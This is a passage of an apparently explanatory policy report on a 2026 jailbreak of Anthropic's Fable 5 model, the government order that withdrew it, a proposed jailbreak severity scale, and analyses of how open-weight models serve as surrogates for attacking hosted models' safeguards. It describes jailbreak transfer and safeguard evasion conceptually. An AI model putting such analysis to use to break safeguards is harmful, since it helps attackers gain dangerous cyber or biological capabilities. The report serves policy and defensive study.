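More importantly, the comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon reported, and an attacker with the same technique would try it on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to a Mythos-level model, but it doesn't describe any tests on flaws that weaker models miss. It also doesn't say how much information it gave the other models. This matters because finding a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program.

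The safeguards could have failed without helping attackers. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should block. Anthropic counts finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, and the classifiers let some of these requests through. It counts developing exploits as high-risk, which the classifiers should block. By that list, Fable 5 probably should have refused to write the exploit demonstration, even though Haiku 4.5 could write it too. But Anthropic describes everything the technique unlocked as routine defensive work.

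### The government's concern

Public accounts of the government's reasoning are mostly second-hand, and they don't fully agree. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Commerce directive* cites an Axios report that officials were worried about a jailbreak said to get around the safeguards for chemistry and biology as well as cybersecurity. That would be far more serious than the technique Anthropic describes. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* mentions only cybersecurity, and adds that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block the kind of search that Amazon's researchers got it to perform.

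There was a reasonable case for caution even if the jailbreak worked only for hacking. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so a jailbreak of it could matter much more than one of Haiku 4.5. Three days after release, officials could hardly have known how far this jailbreak extended.

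But the order was an odd way to deal with that risk. It also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users had never needed to get past Fable 5's safeguards. It restricted access by nationality, so its terms would have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and no order could have recalled the copies of Kimi K2.7 that people had already downloaded. If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed none of the help Amazon had demonstrated, and could only have prevented whatever else the technique might have unlocked.

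Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, called the move "simply cartoonish", according to Steptoe. Ball couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme concern for national security. Mowshowitz also criticized it, saying that no good policy gets announced just after five o'clock on a Friday.

Others have reasons to distrust a developer's verdict on its own jailbreaks. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen when FAR.AI reports problems, but they dispute the severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave's complaint is about the industry in general, but Anthropic did dispute the severity in this case, and it also chose the tests that supported its view.

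The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't show who was right. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. They might have done that if the original jailbreak was trivial, or if they thought it was serious but were satisfied with the fix. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, that favours Anthropic's side of the dispute, but Anthropic is the source for CAISI's opinion.

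### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that the episode had exposed the lack of an agreed standard for developers deciding which jailbreaks to fix first and for governments deciding when to step in. The company began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 came back. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

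Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
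| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public, or nearly so |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that produces expert-level exploits but needs an expert prompter would score high on the first and low on the second. Capability gain drops if many outputs are wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good ones.

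According to SecurityBrief UK, assessors add the four scores to get an initial rating. They can raise that rating but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick fix or attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one.

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the other scores don't count and it is rated CJS-0, even if it is public, easy to use and effective on many targets. Amazon's jailbreak would therefore be rated informational if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right and the technique does nothing more. If the technique could also find one kind of flaw that no other model finds, all four scores would count, and the rating could be much higher. The rating depends heavily on how thoroughly someone has tested the jailbreak and the alternatives.

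### How the same output can lose its severity

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak scores high on capability gain if it lets the model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool can. If the jailbreak finds only Log4Shell, it scores zero on breadth. The other two scores depend on how much prompting skill the jailbreak takes and how hard it is to obtain.

The total might understate the danger, because a secret technique that finds one flaw would score no points for breadth and few or none for discoverability. Assessors could use their discretion to raise the rating in such cases.

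Today the same output scores zero for capability gain because scanners already detect Log4Shell. The jailbreak is therefore rated CJS-0, regardless of its other three scores.

A lower score doesn't always mean people are safer. Scanners reduced the value of finding Log4Shell partly by helping defenders find and fix it. An open-weight model that can write a working exploit would also reduce the score to zero, but the vulnerable systems might still be unpatched. Blocking the jailbreak would achieve little in either case, so the low score is a sensible guide to how urgently the provider should respond. But it would mislead a government that used it to judge the total risk of an attack.

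Open-weight releases lower these scores for especially long. If the only alternative is another hosted model, its provider can strengthen the safeguards or withdraw it, which makes the jailbreak more valuable again. No provider can do that to a model people have already downloaded. The lag between closed and open models therefore roughly limits how long a jailbreak can keep a high score for any particular task.

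Anthropic also uses this comparison to help decide what Fable 5 refuses. It aims to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, but sees a benefit in letting defenders use Fable 5 to find flaws those models can easily find. As open models improve, more searches for flaws should move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one. Anthropic intends to block exploits and malware even when other tools can produce them.

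### What the case says about open-weight models

Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it, and none of the accounts cited here mentions a surrogate or gradients. That fits the contests and the records of misuse, in which people mostly succeeded with ordinary language. The researchers may have used an open-weight model in private, but they had less reason to than a criminal would. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and is a Glasswing partner, so its staff presumably were not very worried about losing their accounts over a safety test.

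Kimi K2.7's only known role in the case was as a point of comparison. Hosted models could do the same work, so on Anthropic's figures the capability gain would still have been zero if Moonshot had never released the weights, unless those hosted models also needed jailbreaking.

The repair was similarly narrow. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Someone who kept trying might still get through, but Anthropic says the information in those rare cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and the failed attempts would leave many blocked requests in its logs. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier will block a new one. In July, FAR.AI tested recombinations of many other known techniques and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

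Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting its model back on sale. Anthropic is the source for what Amazon's technique unlocked, how the weaker models performed and what CAISI concluded. The Decoder's account of the tests repeats Anthropic's announcement, so it isn't independent confirmation. Anyone with the list of flaws from Amazon's report could check part of Anthropic's account by downloading Kimi K2.7 and seeing whether it finds the same flaws.

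### The scale since July

Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for security researchers, to collect reports of possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

Security specialists compared the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate flaws in ordinary software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also looks for lessons in the later systems EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC, which helps organisations decide how urgently to respond. The CJS scale covers likelihood only indirectly, through ease of weaponization and discoverability.

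*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. The rating is based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the forum, so the proposal may well have developed from their earlier draft.

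In early July, the Center for AI Safety cited a Financial Times report that the White House was speeding up work on a more systematic way to approve models, and that CAISI and the National Security Agency would likely play a central part. If these agencies adopt a severity scale, they will have to decide whether to accept a developer's own tests of what weaker models can do.

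## Analyses of open release and safeguard spending

When a developer releases another open-weight model, people can misuse it directly or use it to break the safeguards of hosted models. The main published analyses of open release estimate the first risk but cover the second briefly or not at all.

### Two parts of the added risk

Suppose attackers want help with 100 harmful tasks. The open-weight models already available can do $a$ of them. A hosted model can do all of those and some others, $h$ in total, and an attacker has a chance $p$ of getting past its safeguards. After the new release, open models can do $a'$ of the tasks and the chance of breaking the hosted model's safeguards is $p'$. The number of tasks an attacker can expect to get done rises by

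$$(a'-a)(1-p) + (h-a')(p'-p).$$

The first term is misuse of the new model itself, excluding help that attackers could already have got by jailbreaking the hosted model. The second term is the help the new model gives attackers in breaking the hosted model's safeguards, counting only tasks that open models still can't do.

As an example, suppose $a = 60$, $h = 80$ and $p = 17\%$. The value of $p$ comes from Panfilov and colleagues' median curve, for an attack-writing model that scores 85% on their exam and a target that scores 90%.

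| New open-weight model | Tasks open models can now do | Chance of a jailbreak | Tasks added by its own misuse | Tasks added by help against the hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to those already out | 61 | 17% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Much more capable, but no better for attacks | 70 | 17% | 8.3 | 0 |
| Much stronger attack writer | 61 | 31% | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Close relative of the hosted model | 61 | 50% | 0.8 | 6.3 |

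In the first row, attackers already have a tool as good as the new one, so the release gives them no extra help against the hosted model. Real releases probably still add a little, because attacks developed on several surrogates tend to transfer better, as O-Attack's did.

The 31% in the third row comes from the same curve, at the point where the model writing the attacks is as capable as its target. An open model of that ability would add nothing if attackers could already get an equally capable hosted model to write the attacks. The 50% in the last row is an assumption. Image jailbreaks transferred well between near-copies in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has published a test of transfer between a hosted model and a closely related open one.

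The second term also shrinks as open models catch up with hosted ones, because attackers have less reason to break the hosted model. The models that help most in attacks on hosted models, relative to the harm from misusing the released models directly, are therefore good attack tools that can't do the dangerous tasks themselves. Examples are image encoders and small models trained to write jailbreaks, which a policy aimed at the largest models would not cover.

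Ten small releases like the one in the first row, each adding one task, would together add 8.3 tasks, as many as the single large release in the second row.

### What the published frameworks count

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step method for estimating the marginal risk of open models:

1. Name the threat and the people behind it.
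2. Describe the risk that would exist without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies against these steps, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. In two analyses of their own, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The judgement about software flaws was reasonable in early 2024 but is now out of date, because GLM-5.3 has turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits.

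None of the seven kinds of misuse is an attack on a closed model. The paper lists the 2023 transfer attack by Zou and colleagues among the benefits of open models, as an example of research they made possible.

This omission can distort the comparison between open and closed release. If earlier open models have made closed models' safeguards easier to break, then counting the weaknesses of those safeguards, as Kapoor and colleagues sensibly recommend, makes closed release look more dangerous and the next open release look harmless by comparison.

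*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) is the US government's main study of the subject. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, wrote it for the president. The report counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater for open models than for closed ones, is greater than the risk from other technologies and smaller AI models, and comes from future releases, beyond the risk from models already public. The third condition matches the calculation above, where only the changes from $a$ to $a'$ and from $p$ to $p'$ count.

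NTIA devotes two sentences to how open models can help attackers exploit closed ones. It warns that experiments on open weights can reveal ways to exploit proprietary models, because open models are easier to manipulate and can share properties with closed ones. It also says that attackers can use open models to exploit flaws in other AI models, for instance through prompt injection. It doesn't estimate how much either risk matters.

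It also leaves out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. That would exclude many of the relevant tools, including O-Attack's encoders and the 7-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues retrained to write jailbreaks. NTIA acknowledges that parameter counts can be a poor guide to what a model can do.

NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, track how far open models trail closed ones, and prepare to act if the risks grew. It acknowledged that under this plan, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had released a model with a dangerous ability.

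The open-model developer Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, but in November 2026 it and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise working on AI safety, published one for open-weight models in general. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends a wider safety margin for open release than for hosted release, because a developer can't add safeguards afterwards. Its list of misuse risks includes stripped safeguards, lost oversight and unlabelled AI content, but not attacks on hosted models.

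### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

OpenAI tried to measure the worst that a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical skill, relevant training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The researchers first retrained the model to refuse almost nothing, without making it less capable. They then trained it to use a web browser on biology problems and, separately, to solve 264 hacking challenges.

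In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's hosted o3 on one of the company's own tests and lower on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, and in outside tests with SecureBio it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and no version could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk threshold, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add only a little risk.

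They didn't retrain the rival open models in the same way. That probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to its rivals, which is safer than understating it. They also left out the ability to improve AI systems, because they considered gpt-oss far from dangerous in that area.

The tests covered only the first term of the calculation. They didn't measure whether gpt-oss would help anyone attack OpenAI's hosted models, although it might share those models' weaknesses because OpenAI trained it with its latest safety methods. In one small later test, conversations practised on gpt-oss-120b worked no better on GPT-5 than on Gemini 3 Flash, which suggests that sharing a developer with the target doesn't help attackers much.

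OpenAI could test this much better than outsiders can. It has the weights of both models, so it could measure how similarly they represent the same prompts. Angell and colleagues found that this similarity predicts transfer. OpenAI could also develop attacks on gpt-oss and on rival open models, send both sets to its hosted models, and compare the success rates to estimate $p' - p$ directly.

Because small steps can add up, Wallace and colleagues also recommend considering the absolute level of risk, not only the marginal risk.

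### A game about disclosure

Developers who publish details of their defences may help attackers choose a better surrogate. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested this with nine attacks and 181 image classifiers, but no language models. Some classifiers were defended against slightly altered images and others were not. Attackers generally did better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended.

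For one attack on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the targets misclassified this share of the pictures:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the defender must reveal which model it uses, it does best with a defended one. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate and causes errors on 36.4% of pictures. If the choice is secret, the defender does best by using an undefended model 21.5% of the time, which stops the attacker from reliably matching it. The error rate is then 36.1%, about a third of a percentage point lower than with disclosure.

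Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for each attack on two sets of pictures. Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. These losses are small, but the attacker learned only whether the target had a defence, not how it worked.

The choice of surrogate mattered much more. On the other set of pictures, the same attack raised the error rate of defended classifiers by 3.4 points when the attacker used undefended surrogates and by 17.2 points when the attacker used a defended one. If language models behave similarly, an open model with strong safety training may be more useful for practising attacks than one that rarely refuses. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' results are weak evidence for this, since attacks practised on the two gpt-oss models transferred better on average than those practised on Llama 3.1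 70B.

The rest of the game doesn't apply well to hosted language models. An attacker can usually tell whether a service has strong classifiers by sending a few plainly harmful requests, and no provider should leave its biology safeguards off a fifth of the time. Providers could instead switch at random between different classifiers, which Davies and colleagues thought might help against Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

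### From jailbreak effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate how much harm a provider would prevent by making a jailbreak harder to find. A provider needs this estimate to decide what to spend on safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

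The provider first has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. It then pays a red team to get them answered and records how long each person takes. The provider doesn't ban the red team's accounts during the evaluation, because that would interrupt the work. Instead, it measures how long it takes to get around a ban in a separate test and adds that time to the total.

The next step converts time into harm. Let $n$ be the number of people who attempt an attack each year, $D$ the damage from a successful one, $f(t)$ the distribution of the time they are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$. The expected harm is

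$$R = nD\int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt.$$

Safeguards delay the attacker. If an attacker with an unprotected model would have a certain chance of success after time $t$, and evading the safeguards takes a further time $E$, then

$$p_{\text{protected}}(t + E) = p_{\text{unprotected}}(t).$$

The risk from the protected model is $R$ calculated with this delayed curve minus $R$ calculated for a world where nobody deploys an AI assistant.

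Suppose 20 people a year each spend ten weeks on an attack. An unprotected hosted model gives them a one-point chance of success for every week they use it, and working without AI gives them a tenth of a point per week. A weaker open model, if one is available, gives them half a point per week. Attackers choose whichever route is best:

| Time needed to jailbreak the hosted model | Successful attacks a year, no capable open model | Successful attacks a year, open model available |
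|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 weeks | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 weeks | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 9 weeks | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Before the open model is released, raising the jailbreak time from six weeks to nine prevents 0.6 attacks a year. After the release, the same increase prevents none, because attackers who face a six-week delay already do better with the open model.

An open model can also increase harm by speeding up jailbreaking. If it can't do the dangerous task itself but cuts the search for a jailbreak from six weeks to two, successful attacks double from 0.8 to 1.6 a year. A safety case would include this effect if the red team could use the same open models as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues require the red team to have at least the resources of the attackers it represents. They also want it to keep searching after release, including for jailbreaks sold on black markets.

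Clymer and colleagues' example concerns novices with less than $30,000, not governments or criminal groups. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appears after release, and the risk takes three months to cross the danger threshold because a novice needs that long to make progress. The provider therefore has time to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month. This reasoning doesn't work for a harm that takes only a few requests, such as obtaining one exploit for an unpatched flaw. They call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. It is probably more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting how many attacks will succeed.

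### Choosing what to spend on

Stronger classifiers lengthen the jailbreak time $E$ for most routes. They are a good defence against attacks practised on open models, since a downloaded model usually has no classifiers to practise against. Their main drawback is that they block legitimate work, as security researchers found with Claude Fable 5.

Monitoring across accounts makes it harder to search for attacks on the live model. Hiding token probabilities makes each query less informative, though it also hinders people who use the probabilities for grading or research. Neither measure affects a search that the attacker runs privately on an open model. Both could therefore push attackers towards using open models as surrogates and increase the marginal uplift from those models. Because total risk can fall even as that uplift rises, a provider should judge the measures by their effect on total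 risk.

A shared minimum standard would matter most where several hosted models can do the same harmful task, since attackers can choose the one that is easiest to break. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory, capability-based rules on testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A company that already pays for strong safeguards has a commercial reason to want its competitors to do the same. The argument for a common minimum is sound despite that motive, but only until open models can do the task too.

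Preparing society for attacks reduces the harm whichever route attackers take. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, it lowers the damage from a successful attack or the chance that one succeeds. In the example with an open model available and a jailbreak that takes six weeks, defences that halved every attacker's chance of success would prevent 0.5 attacks a year. AISI describes the capability lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best hosted models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. For software, that could mean using AI to find and repair flaws. It is less clear which biological defences anyone could finish in a few months.

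### Three positions on open release

The case for restricting open release is that a release can't be undone. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Papadatos argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can. The case for restriction is strongest for biology, where hosted models are hard to jailbreak.

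A restriction on open releases works only if it covers the developers of the strongest open models. The strongest one is Chinese, so stopping only American releases would do little to delay attackers. A restriction also cannot remove the image encoders and language models people already have.

Developers can also release a model in stages. Casper and colleagues discuss giving users partial access first, so the developer can watch for unexpected misuse and change its plans before publishing the weights. OpenAI staged its 2019 release of GPT-2 by size, publishing four versions between February and November, and found no evidence of misuse during that time. Hosting a model before publishing its weights would also let a developer test whether it helps attack other hosted models.

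Supporters of open release argue that defenders need models they control. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated. But hosted models have a serious disadvantage for defenders, because a provider or government can withdraw them, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. AISI notes that open models let people work without sending private data to a provider, and that some safety research requires access to weights. Research on open models has also helped providers, since Zou and colleagues warned the companies about their transfer attack before publishing it.

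How much wide access to a model helps defenders depends on the kind of harm. Wide access to a model that is good at finding software flaws has a clear benefit, because once a defender has found and patched a flaw, an attacker can't use it against that system. There is no equivalent patch for a biological weapon, and the harm may be far larger.

The third option is to protect a hosted model's dangerous abilities only while they exceed those of open models. The calculation above supports this option, since long jailbreak times stop preventing attacks once an equally good open model is available. It would also spare legitimate users from blocks that no longer have any benefit. Anthropic uses similar logic in its severity scale, which rates a jailbreak as merely informational if other tools can do the same thing.

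It is hard to tell when hosted models have lost their lead over open ones. An open model may match a hosted one on a benchmark but fail at longer tasks, or need hardware that most attackers don't have. A provider that removes a safeguard also loses the alerts it produces, which can reveal who is planning an attack. NTIA similarly argues that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another. A provider could reasonably relax its refusals in an area where open models have caught up and still watch for suspicious accounts.

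### How current rules and bills treat open models

The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. According to The Next Web, the framework didn't cover open models as of August 2026. Developers can't add safeguards to open models after release.

Several proposals in Congress would create binding duties. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Unless the bill exempts them, large developers of open models would have the same duties as large developers of hosted ones.

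In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reports that negotiators on a Senate draft wanted to go further by giving AI companies a legal duty of care, letting the government block unsafe models and overriding state AI laws. To block an open model, the government would have to act before its release.

Rules that depend on revenue could miss a small company that gives away a powerful model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft Great American AI Act would count a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. By contrast, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use revenue only to decide which frontier developers count as large.

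Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Attackers could use an American model as a surrogate just as well as a Chinese one, so the bill would not reduce the help that open models give them against hosted models.

The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models from its obligations, as Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024. In the version adopted that year, the exemption mainly covers documentation and doesn't apply to general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers of those models must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights.

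Some duties are much harder for developers of open models to meet. Kapoor and colleagues warned that these developers might find it impossible to follow rules that make them responsible for how people later use a model. Developers of open and closed models can both test before release, and regulators could require tests of a new open model to measure whether it makes the safeguards of closed models easier to break.
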